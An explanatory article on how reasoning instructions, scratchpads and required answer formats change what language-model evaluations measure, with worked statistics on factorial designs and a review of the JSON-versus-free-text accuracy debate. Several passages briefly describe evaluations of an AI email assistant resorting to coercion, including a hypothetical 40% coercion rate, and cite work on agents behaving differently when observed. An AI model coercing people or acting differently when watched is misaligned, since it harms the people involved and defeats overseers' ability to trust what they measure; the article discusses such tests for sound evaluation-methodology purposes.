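# How Output Formats and Reasoning Steps in Prompts Change the Behaviour Measured in Language Model Evaluations

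## What changes when a test asks a model to reason first or to answer in a set format?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, from a person or another program and responds by continuing it. To study how these models behave towards other parties, researchers describe a situation in the prompt, such as two players choosing at the same moment, a buyer and a seller haggling, or one debater trying to change another's mind. They run the prompt many times and count how often the model responds in each way.

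Nearly every prompt of this kind also contains an instruction on how to answer. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. One version of the prompt ends with "Reply with only the letter of your choice". Another asks the model to think step by step and end with a sentence naming its choice. The rules and prizes are the same in both. Researchers need an instruction like these because a program called a parser has to find the decision in each of thousands of responses. The instruction also determines what text comes before the decision, and a language model computes its decision from all of that text.

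### What the tests record

The simplest tests are games with one choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player then earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates ($5 instead of $3) or defects ($1 instead of nothing). Yet if both defect, they get $1 each when they could have had $3 each. Researchers usually report the share of runs in which the model cooperates.

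The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have $10 each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it, so each player does best by keeping everything. But if all four keep everything, each ends with $10, while if all four contribute everything, each ends with $20. If one player keeps everything and the other three contribute everything, the one ends with $25 and the others with $15 each. With *n* players and a pot that the experimenter multiplies by *m*, the dilemma exists when *m* is greater than 1 and less than *n*. The measure is the average contribution.

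Negotiation tests run over many turns and record how the talks end. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena. In one game, a seller with a production cost of 40 units meets a buyer willing to pay 60, and neither knows the other's figure. The buyer's payoff is 60 minus the final price. They report average payoffs and win rates across the games, where a player wins by ending with more resources than the other side. Some negotiations have no numerical payoffs. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had five agents bargain over a regulation for up to fifteen turns and recorded whether they reached a compromise, reached a consensus or left the decision to an authority.

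A persuasion test has a persuader, the model that argues for a position, and a persuadee, the model or person it tries to persuade. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the persuadee first answers a question alone, then gets a message arguing for a different answer and responds again. The persuasion rate is the share of cases in which the second answer is the one the persuader argued for. Cases where the persuadee keeps its first answer form a second group, and all other cases, including invalid replies, form a third.

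### One token at a time

A language model does not produce a whole response in one go. It builds the response from tokens, short units of text such as a whole word or part of one, and generates them one after another. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. The longer text then serves as the input for the next step. For a prompt *x* and a response made of tokens *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

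P(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ | *x*) = P(*z*₁ | *x*) × P(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor depends on the prompt and on every token the model has already generated.

Now take a decision *a*, for example "defect". In an answer-only condition the model must give its decision at once, with no text before it, and the probability of that decision is simply

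P(*a* | *x*)

In a reasoning-first condition the model first writes a reasoning text *r* and then decides. Many different texts could appear at that point, so the probability of the decision is a sum over all of them:

Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*)

Here Σᵣ means "add up over every possible reasoning text *r*". P(*r* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *r* after the prompt *x*, and P(*a* | *x*, *r*) is the probability of the decision *a* given both the prompt and the reasoning.

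As an invented example, suppose a model defects half the time when it has to answer at once. When it reasons first, it works through the payoffs in 70% of its texts and focuses on what both players could gain together in the other 30%. It defects with probability 0.95 after the first kind of text and 0.10 after the second. Its overall rate of defection is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695, so asking for reasoning has raised defection from 50% to about 70% without any change to the model or the game.

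The two expressions can differ, even though summing over all the cases normally gives back the original probability, because *a* is a different event in each. In the answer-only condition, *a* is the event that the decision comes directly after the prompt, whereas in the reasoning-first condition it is the event that the decision comes after the model has generated other text. Training may bring the two probabilities close together, but nothing in how the model generates text forces them to be equal. The prompts also differ, because "think step by step" is itself part of *x*.

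There are too many possible reasoning texts to compute the sum directly, so researchers estimate it by running the prompt repeatedly. Each run samples one reasoning text and one decision, and the share of runs that end in *a* approximates the sum. Only text before the decision counts, so a model that answers "defect" and then explains itself has still made an answer-only choice.

### Who reads the reasoning and who controls its length

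"Reasoning on" can mean several different arrangements, and they differ in ways that matter once there is another party in the scenario.

| Condition | Text before the decision | Who can read it | Who controls its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | None | No one | The researcher, by forbidding it |
| Visible reasoning | Free reasoning in the response itself | The researcher and anyone who receives the response | The model, up to a cap on output |
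| Private scratchpad | Free reasoning in a marked part of the output | The researcher, but no other party in the scenario | The model, up to a cap on output |
| Structured notes | Entries under fixed headings | The researcher, but no other party in the scenario | The researcher, through the headings and a limit on each |
| Provider reasoning mode | Reasoning that the developer built into the model | Often no one outside the developer, except as a summary | The model, guided by a setting and a cap |

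In a conversation, a model's visible reasoning comes before its own decision and also becomes part of what the other side reads. Zhao and colleagues separate these two roles by running the same persuader twice, once with its reasoning passed on to the persuadee and once with it held back. This distinction disappears in a one-shot game with no live opponent, since only the researcher reads the response.

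Whether a scratchpad is private depends on the software around the model. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness, which builds the prompt, sends it to the model and processes the answer. In NegotiationArena, the harness removes the part marked as reasoning before it forwards a message to the other agent. The negotiation prompt in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) has a similar part headed THINKING, with a note that researchers log this text but never send it to the user. "Private" therefore means hidden from the other parties in the scenario, while the researcher can read everything and may have told the model so.

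Researchers can also vary whether the model gets a scratchpad. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) tested whether a model acting as a company's email assistant would resort to coercion, with a scratchpad in some trials and without one in others. A second model graded only the emails sent and the decisions made, not the scratchpad text. A model given a scratchpad may leave it empty and act straight away, which makes the trial effectively answer-only.

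Structured notes give a model less choice of topic than a free scratchpad does. In Andric's experiment, each agent kept a private notebook with five fields: its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. Each field could hold at most five sentences, and the agent overwrote all five fields on every turn. Because the researcher chose the headings, any effect of the notes could come from the headings or from the act of writing.

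### Reasoning that the provider controls

Provider reasoning mode is the hardest of these arrangements to describe exactly, because researchers cannot see much of what happens in it. A developer trains the model to reason before it answers and offers a setting that scales the amount. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, calls this setting reasoning effort, with levels that range from "none" to "max" on some models. Google offers thinking levels for its Gemini models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, effort is only soft guidance, and the strict limit is a separate cap on the total number of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the model determines whether to reason, and for how long, on each request. Two runs at the same setting can therefore contain very different amounts of reasoning, and one may contain none.

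Providers mostly withhold the reasoning text. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, and OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models. The full text is available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how people who run its open-weight model gpt-oss can handle this text. The blog post *what is reasoning* points out that the effort setting in gpt-oss works as a change to the prompt, since choosing low effort amounts to adding the line "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input.

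As of late 2026, researchers cannot switch this reasoning off on several leading models. Anthropic rejects requests to do so for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, as does OpenAI for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Google warns that its "minimal" level, where a model offers it, does not guarantee that thinking is off. In the answer-only condition, a researcher can therefore write "reply with one letter" and receive exactly one letter, but only after the model has generated hundreds of unseen reasoning tokens. In the notation above, the researcher believes they are measuring P(*a* | *x*) but is measuring the sum over the unseen *r*. Foster ran the answer-only condition on three open-weight models on local hardware, and ran the three commercial models only with reasoning on.

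A prompt that asks a model to reason first might conceivably be refused, depending on its wording. Anthropic notes that, on several of its recent models, the service may refuse a request that tries to draw the model's internal reasoning into the visible response.

### The form of the answer

The output format, the form the answer must take, is a separate choice from the reasoning condition. Five forms are common:

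- A single letter or word, as in Foster's answer-only prompt.
- A closing sentence after free text, such as "Therefore, I choose J."
- Tagged text, in which labels mark off each part of the response. Bianchi and colleagues use tags for the agent's name, resources, goal, reasoning, answer, message and proposed trade.
- JSON, a notation of named fields and values that programs can read directly. The negotiators in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) return a JSON object with a field for the message and further fields for proposing a contract, accepting one or ending the talks.
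- A closed list of actions. Andric's agents must pick SUPPORT, OPPOSE, CONCEDE, COUNTER or EXIT, and add a short rationale.

Real tests mix free text with set formats. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) asks for two or three sentences of dialogue followed by a JSON action. Whatever the format, designers need a rule for responses the parser cannot read. Often the test records a fallback action in place of the missing decision.

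A researcher can ask for a format in the prompt, which makes the format likely but does not guarantee it, or use software that enforces the format while the model generates, a technique called constrained decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that before each token, the software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output and draws from those that remain. If the response so far is `{"choice": "` and the only legal values are J and F, every token that could not begin one of those values gets probability zero. The output then fits the format even when, as *OmniStruct* (2025) notes, the model has not fully understood the format instruction or would not have followed it.

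Enforcing a format guarantees only the form of the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a JSON response can follow every rule of its format and still be false. Blocking tokens can also hide how little probability the model gave to the allowed answers. Suppose a model gives the letter J a probability of 0.06 and F 0.04, and the remaining 0.90 goes to tokens that would begin a sentence of reasoning or a refusal. If the software blocks all tokens except J and F, it rescales their probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. The test then records a 60–40 preference for J, even though the two letters together had only a tenth of the original probability.

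For a one-token answer, the rescaling preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the allowed options. Longer formats can change these ratios, because the software checks at each step only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable that ending is under the model. *ATLAS-RTC* (2026) cites earlier work which found that simple blocking can distort the model's distribution in this way.

### One prompt in four versions

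The following invented prompt puts the pieces together. All four versions share this text, in which J stands for cooperating and F for defecting:

> You and another player each pick J or F at the same time. If you both pick J, you get $3 each. If you both pick F, you get $1 each. If one of you picks J and the other picks F, the one who picked F gets $5 and the other gets nothing. You will play once.

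Only the final instruction differs.

| Version | Final instruction | Reasoning before the decision | Form of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Answer with J or F. Write nothing else." | **None** | **Single letter** |
| B | "Reason step by step, then finish with: Therefore, I choose J (or F)." | **Visible** | **Closing sentence** |
| C | "Reason inside `<notes>` tags, which the other player will not see. Then put J or F inside `<choice>` tags." | **Private scratchpad** | **Tagged text** |
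| D | "Answer with `{"choice": "J"}` or `{"choice": "F"}`. Write nothing else." | **None** | **JSON** |

A and D differ only in the form of the decision. A and B differ in both reasoning and form, so a gap in cooperation between them has at least two possible causes, and separating those causes requires further versions. B and C both put reasoning first, but C changes the form and adds a statement about who will read the text. That statement is part of *x*, and could shift the reasoning or the choice even though there is no other player to read the text.

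Version D also shows how a format can unintentionally determine whether a model reasons before it chooses. A researcher might add a "reason" field to the JSON object to record an explanation. If "reason" comes before "choice", the model reasons first, but if it comes after, the model has already chosen and the explanation cannot affect the decision.

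## How can the effect of one prompt feature be isolated?

The effect of a prompt feature is the difference between how often the model makes a given decision when the prompt has the feature and how often it does so when the prompt lacks the feature but is otherwise identical. Researchers cannot observe one person under both conditions at the same moment, but they can come close with a language model by sending it the same scenario hundreds of times, each in a fresh conversation, and changing only one sentence between conditions. But the sentences that researchers want to compare usually differ in several ways.

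### Several changes in one instruction

Foster's two final instructions differ in both the reasoning and the form of the decision, like versions A and B of the invented prompt. They also lead to outputs of different lengths, a single token for one and possibly hundreds for the other. A treatment that changes several things at once is called bundled. Comparing the two instructions is still useful in practice because it shows what happens when someone swaps one whole instruction for the other, but it cannot show which part made the difference.

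Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, list the comparisons that their prompts support. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer as simulated participants in foreign-policy experiments. The first prompt gave the model a real respondent's survey answers and asked for a direct response. The second added an instruction to reason step by step, and the third kept the direct response but added a written portrait of the respondent. Comparing the first prompt with the second isolates the effect of the reasoning instruction, and comparing the first with the third isolates the effect of the portrait. The second and third prompts differ in both features, so a gap between their results could come from either feature or both.

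Researchers can also accidentally change two features at once, when a change to one alters the other. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open-weight models problems in mathematics and logic, and found that many wrote out their working even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. On school mathematics, the researchers then added five example questions, with answers but no working, before the real one. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 percentage points. When they prevented reasoning in both conditions, adding the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples probably lowered accuracy in the first comparison because they nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, reducing the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%.

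### Two features, four cells

A researcher can separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of format by testing every combination of the two. Two reasoning conditions and two formats give a two-by-two design with four combinations, called cells. The table shows this design with invented results for the prisoner's dilemma prompt from the previous section, where J means cooperate.

| | Decision as a letter | Decision as JSON |
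|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only** | "Answer with J or F. Write nothing else." **60 of 100 runs cooperate** | "Answer with `{"choice": "J"}` or `{"choice": "F"}`. Write nothing else." **50 of 100** |
| **Reasoning-first** | "Reason step by step. Then write J or F alone on the last line." **40 of 100** | "Reason step by step. Then write `{"choice": "J"}` or `{"choice": "F"}` alone on the last line." **45 of 100** |

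Each column uses one form of the decision and each row uses one reasoning condition, so moving along a column or a row changes only one of the two.

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of cooperation in two cells, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ runs. The estimated effect is the difference *p*₂ − *p*₁. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true difference because of chance, is

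SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the components of this formula and the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the letter column, reasoning changes cooperation by 40 − 60 = −20 points. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.069, or 6.9 points, so the interval runs from −33.6 to −6.4. In the JSON column, the change is −5 points, with an interval from −18.8 to +8.8.

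It is tempting to conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation when the model answers with a letter but not when it answers in JSON. To test that, the researcher has to compare the two effects with each other. The interaction is the difference between the differences. With A for answer-only, R for reasoning-first, L for letter and J for JSON,

interaction = (*p*RJ − *p*AJ) − (*p*RL − *p*AL) = (45 − 50) − (40 − 60) = +15 points

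Its standard error is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over all four cells, here 9.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +34.4 points and includes zero, so these 400 runs do not establish that the effect of reasoning depends on the format. Researchers sometimes infer an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this inference among the reasons why so many studies appear to have found interactions.

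The researcher could also average the effect of reasoning over the two formats, which gives −12.5 points with a standard error of 4.9. Clinical researchers, who use the same design to test two treatments in one trial, call this an analysis "at the margins" (*Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently*). The average is more precise because it uses all 400 runs, but if the true effects were −20 and −5, it would describe neither format. The guideline *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials* therefore recommends that researchers state how they treat the other factor when they define an effect.

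Now suppose the researcher had run only two cells, answer-only with a letter and reasoning-first with JSON. Cooperation falls from 60% to 45%, a bundled effect of −15 points. How much of this is due to reasoning depends on the order in which the features are added. Adding reasoning first attributes −20 points to reasoning and +5 to JSON, while adding JSON first attributes −10 to JSON and −5 to reasoning. When two features interact, a bundled effect has no unique division between them, so a researcher who knew the size of one part could not simply subtract it to find the other.

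An interaction in percentage points can arise because a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. If only 5% of answer-only runs cooperated in JSON, for example, reasoning could not lower that rate by 20 points. The standard error formula also fails when every run ends the same way, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Andric had groups of 15 negotiations that all ended without agreement, and used the Wilson interval instead, which puts the underlying rate of failure in such a group at 80% or more.

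In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) used a larger design of this kind to test reasoning and writing. They tested free and structured answers, each with built-in reasoning on and off. They also separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, by running the same request with and without software that blocks invalid tokens. In a further version, the model answered in free text before it received a second request to put its answer into the format, so the format request could not influence the first answer.

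### How many runs an interaction needs

If each cell has *n* runs and the rates are near 50%, each cell adds about 0.25/*n* to the squared standard error. A simple difference uses two cells, for a total of 0.5/*n*, and an interaction uses four, for a total of 1/*n*. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the simple difference therefore takes 2*n* runs per cell in twice as many cells, or four times as many runs in total.

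A standard planning rule, which Miller gives in a more general form, turns this into numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per cell is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²

where *V* is 0.5 for a simple difference and 1 for an interaction. For an effect of 15 points, that means about 175 runs per cell for the simple difference and 349 for the interaction, or 350 and roughly 1,400 runs in all. With 100 runs per cell, as in the example, the researcher would detect a true interaction of 15 points only about a third of the time.

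Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, which raises the required sample size further. Data Colada describes a first study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect, followed by a two-by-two study with the same number of participants per cell. If the second factor removes the effect entirely, the follow-up has a 51% chance of detecting the interaction. If it removes only 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs four times as many participants per cell as the first study to have an 80% chance.

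The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) compares an interaction with an averaged effect. In its example, the interaction's standard error is twice as large (9.9 points against 4.9), so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is also half as large as the averaged effect, the number of runs must quadruple again, to 16 times the original.

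### What each control rules out

Even when the format is held constant, a reasoning-first condition differs from an answer-only condition in more than the reasoning itself. The response is longer, the model does more computation before it answers, and it may restate facts just before answering. Researchers add control conditions to test the effect of each difference separately.

| Control | What the researcher runs | Explanation under test |
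|---|---|---|
| Equal token budget | The condition without notes or reasoning, with the same cap on output as the other | The model only needed more room to write |
| Meaningless padding | Dots or numbers in place of reasoning, at a similar length | Extra tokens help whatever they contain |
| Free reflection | A private scratchpad without set fields | Any private reflection would have the same effect as structured notes |
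| Ready-made notes | Notes that the model reads but does not write | Having the information is enough |
| Counterbalancing | Every label and list position paired equally often with every action | The model favours a letter or a position |
| Same weights | One model with reasoning on and off | The models differ in something other than reasoning |

Andric used several of these methods to find out why private notes changed the outcome of negotiations. Agents without notes could write up to 384 tokens per turn, while agents with notes could write 1,024, so Andric reran the condition without notes at 1,024. This rules out the lower limit as the cause, but it does not equalise how much the agents write, because a model with a high limit and a short answer format may still stop after a few dozen tokens.

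Padding with dots controls for actual length. If dots have no effect but reasoning of the same length does, the content of the reasoning probably matters. If dots also change the behaviour, the result is harder to interpret, because a model performs computation at every token, even a meaningless one, and can use it for the task. Early tests found that padding gave commercial models no benefit, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites later work in which 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked steps. Padding therefore removes the readable reasoning without necessarily removing the extra computation. A persuasion experiment described later uses the same kind of control.

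One control on note-taking separates the effect of reflecting from the effect of the headings, and the other separates the effect of the information from the effect of writing it down. The second control fully separates these only if the ready-made notes contain what the agent would have written. Andric's ready-made notes gave each party's record of softening and the number of turns left, but the agents' own notes also covered the open issues and included an assessment of the opponents. A stricter test would copy one agent's notes into the prompt of a second agent at the same point in the same negotiation.

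Counterbalancing keeps preferences unrelated to the game from favouring one action on average, although they still affect each response. Suppose a model picks whichever action comes first in the prompt 80% of the time. If "cooperate" always comes first, the measured cooperation rate is 80%; if it comes first in half the runs, the rate is 50%. Foster used three pairs of letters, assigned each pair to the actions in both possible ways, and listed the actions in both orders, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 prompt variants.

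### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a model marketed for its reasoning with an ordinary one usually doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also tend to differ in size, training data and the later training that shapes how they treat other people. Any of these can affect cooperation or honesty. Running each model a thousand times would measure the difference between them more precisely but wouldn't show what causes it. Zhu and colleagues, who ran 14 leading models on the same tasks, note that attributing the differences in their results to training would require a design that isolates training.

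Foster removed these differences by holding the weights constant in three open-weight models. However, the instruction about the form of the answer changed along with the reasoning mode, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Andric kept the visible answer format the same when switching on the providers' reasoning modes, which rules out format as the cause of any change. But one provider offered only on and off, while others offered levels of effort. If reasoning has a larger effect on one provider's model than on another's, the cause could be the amount of reasoning or something else.

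A researcher using a hosted model also depends on the provider not to change it between conditions. Andric collected the main results in April 2026 and some controls in July, and marked the comparisons that used data from both batches. Alternating the conditions within one batch is safer, because any change in the service then affects all of them.

### When the model does not follow the instruction

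All of these comparisons depend on the model doing what the prompt asks, and often it does not. When Ariel and colleagues told models not to show any working under any circumstances, about a third of the responses were still long. Many of these contained reasoning, though some only restated the question. The problem was larger for Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model from Alibaba, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the answers to competition mathematics questions, it gave long responses to 79% of them. Asking for reasoning improved its accuracy by only 2.7 points over this baseline.

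The researchers then built a stricter baseline. They wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens. Reasoning improved accuracy by 16.0 points over this forced answer. The difference from the result with the earlier baseline is about what one would expect if 79% of the earlier baseline's responses already had the benefit of reasoning, since the remaining 21% of 16.0 is 3.4. However, Ariel and colleagues found that starting the reply and cutting it short changed how some models answered, and concluded that neither baseline isolates reasoning.

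The opposite problem arises when the prompt offers a scratchpad and the model leaves it empty, as could happen in Hryszko's test of coercion. A researcher might discard those runs or compare them with the runs in which the model used the scratchpad, but that comparison can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model resorts to coercion in 40 of 100 runs of a tense scenario and 10 of 100 runs of a calm one. Using the scratchpad makes no difference to either rate, but the model uses it in 80 of the tense runs and 20 of the calm ones. Coercion therefore occurs in 32 + 2 = 34 of the 100 runs where the scratchpad is used and 8 + 8 = 16 of the 100 where it is left empty. The scratchpad appears to more than double coercion only because the model uses it more often in the tense scenario.

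Real models do choose selectively in this way. Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to reason without being asked when questions were harder. Foster offered models a random number generator. Google's Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions in one version of the matching game, but in only 7% in the versions with a larger prize. Comparing the decisions where it used the generator with those where it didn't would therefore mostly compare different versions of the game.

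Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all runs in which the prompt offered a scratchpad with all runs in which it did not, whether or not the model used the scratchpad. In the invented example, the scratchpad has no effect, so the rate is 50 out of 200 with the offer and the same without it. Because the researcher controls the offer, the scenario cannot influence which runs receive it.

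This comparison measures the effect of offering a scratchpad. If the model leaves it empty in many runs, that effect is smaller than the effect of using it. For example, if the offer raises coercion by 6 points and the model uses the scratchpad in 60% of runs, the effect in those runs is 6/0.6 = 10 points, provided the offer changes nothing when the scratchpad stays empty. That condition is doubtful for a language model, because the offer is part of the prompt.

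### Many runs of one prompt

The formulas so far treat each run as a separate piece of evidence. This is correct for one exact prompt, but researchers usually want to know about a game or situation that they could have described in many other ways.

In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 had to answer at once and picked the first-listed action in all 480 replies. Foster had spread those replies over 12 counterbalanced variants, so the pooled share for either action was 50%. Running one variant 480 times would have given 100% or 0%, with no visible uncertainty. The simple formula gives the pooled 50% a standard error of 2.3 points. If the 12 variants were a random sample of possible prompts, the right figure would be about 14 points, because the 40 replies to each variant were identical and gave no more information than one reply.

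Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. With *m* prompts and *K* runs of each, the squared standard error of the average is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / *K*) / *m*

Raising *K* shrinks only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, going from one run per question to four halves the total, but no number of runs could remove more than two thirds of it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored the choice of wording and grading model were 53–70% too small in two applications. Adding data made the resulting confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed around a value that depended on those choices.

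Replies to the same prompt variant tend to be similar, so researchers treat the variant as the unit of evidence. Foster clustered standard errors by variant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. In a two-by-two design, the researcher can run every variant in all four cells, calculate the effect or the interaction for each variant, and then average the results. If a variant's wording raises cooperation equally in every cell, that increase cancels out. The standard error of the average is *s*/√*m*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates across *m* variants.

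Researchers can spread runs over several prompt variants without increasing the total number of runs. Suppose the true effect of reasoning varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a researcher has 96 runs per condition. If all 96 use a single wording, the estimate of the average effect has a standard error of 16.6 points. The researcher would report 7.2, however, because the variation between wordings can't be measured from just one. With eight runs on each of 12 wordings, the standard error is 8.4 points.

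## Does a required output format change the decision or only its readability?

Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of runs when it answers with a letter and in 45% when it answers in JSON. The JSON instruction may have changed the model's choices directly. It may also have shortened, removed or moved the reasoning that came before the choice, in which case the gap is an effect of reasoning. Or the model may have chosen as before, and the parser misread some of its answers. All three could produce these percentages, so a researcher has to examine the responses to find out what happened.

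Most of the evidence comes from questions with right answers, where a change in accuracy is easy to measure.

### The dispute over JSON and reasoning

The debate began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with the structured formats JSON, XML and YAML. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine prompt variants for each format. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems; Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several names joined together; and Shuffled Objects, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps.

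They obtained structured output in three ways. First, they asked for it in the prompt, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Second, they used JSON mode, a setting that makes the model's output valid JSON. Third, they let the model answer in ordinary language and then asked it to convert its answer to the format. In most models, this third method gave nearly the same scores as free text. The table gives average scores in percent for free text and for the first two ways of obtaining JSON.

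| Model | Task | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

In at least one case, the near-zero scores on Last Letter resulted from the order of the JSON fields. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in 100% of its JSON-mode responses. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, but the model gave the joined letters before writing any steps, which turned a reasoning-first condition into an answer-only one. The same thing can happen in a game if the model's JSON object begins with its move. A researcher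 can prevent this by enforcing the field order, or detect it by checking the order in the saved responses.

JSON mode often improved accuracy on classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases in 41.6% of cases when it answered in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduced errors in selecting one.

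Parsing failures probably account for much of another large drop. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% when the prompt asked for JSON with set fields, but the parser could not read 60% of the JSON responses. If the answers in those responses were right as often as the free-text answers, reading them would have recovered 52 of the 63 points lost. When the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, the model scored 87.0%. Parsing failures do not explain every loss, however, because Llama 3 8B lost 42 points on Last Letter when only 0.15% of its JSON responses were unreadable.

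Free text can also cause parsing errors. A program that searched for "The final answer is" followed by a number scored GPT-3.5 Turbo at 43.7% on GSM8K. When a second language model read the answers instead, the score was 75.5%.

In *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of the company .txt, Kurt disputed the findings. The company develops software for enforcing formats, so it has a commercial interest in the question. Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama 3 8B included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't specify a tool, fields or a format. Kurt also rescored one set of saved free-text responses to Last Letter. They scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a few extra patterns that accepted answers such as "AAA R".

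Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with new prompts. Structured output scored 78% on GSM8K against 77% for unstructured output, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. But the developer Dylan Castillo pointed out in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) that the "unstructured" prompts for the first two tasks also showed examples in JSON and asked for JSON answers. So on those two tasks, Kurt measured the effect of enforcing JSON on a model already prompted to write it.

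Castillo rewrote the prompts so that one condition used ordinary text, and still found no meaningful loss from structured output for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o-mini, free text and enforced JSON scored about the same on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects free text scored 95.1% and enforced JSON 89.8%. When the prompt included three worked examples, those scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. Poor prompts had exaggerated the loss originally reported, but improving them did not remove it in every model.

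### Tests on newer models

The larger experiment by Lee and colleagues tested requesting a format separately from enforcing it, and found that the request caused most of the loss in accuracy. Across six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for enforcement. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

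The required format seems to lower accuracy by changing the reasoning. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs, the structured response was shorter than the free one. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format changed the length of the response most, in either direction. When models answered freely first and put the answer into the format in a second step, they recovered most of the lost accuracy.

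A format can also add reasoning. When one model answered logic puzzles in free text, 16% of its responses were guesses with no reasoning, and a format with a required reasoning field prevented this. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed little or no loss when asked to use a format, and two of them did better on the puzzles.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, nevertheless found that a JSON prompt lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score on difficult maths problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. This prompt required much more structure than the reasoning and answer fields that Lee and colleagues used. Fan's JSON instruction was 1,774 characters long and told the model to record its understanding of the problem, the known values, its approach, each step with a check, and the answer. When a control prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose, the model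 scored 80.7%, so the extra content explains about 8 points of the 36-point loss. Much of the rest arose because the model reached its output limit before it finished.

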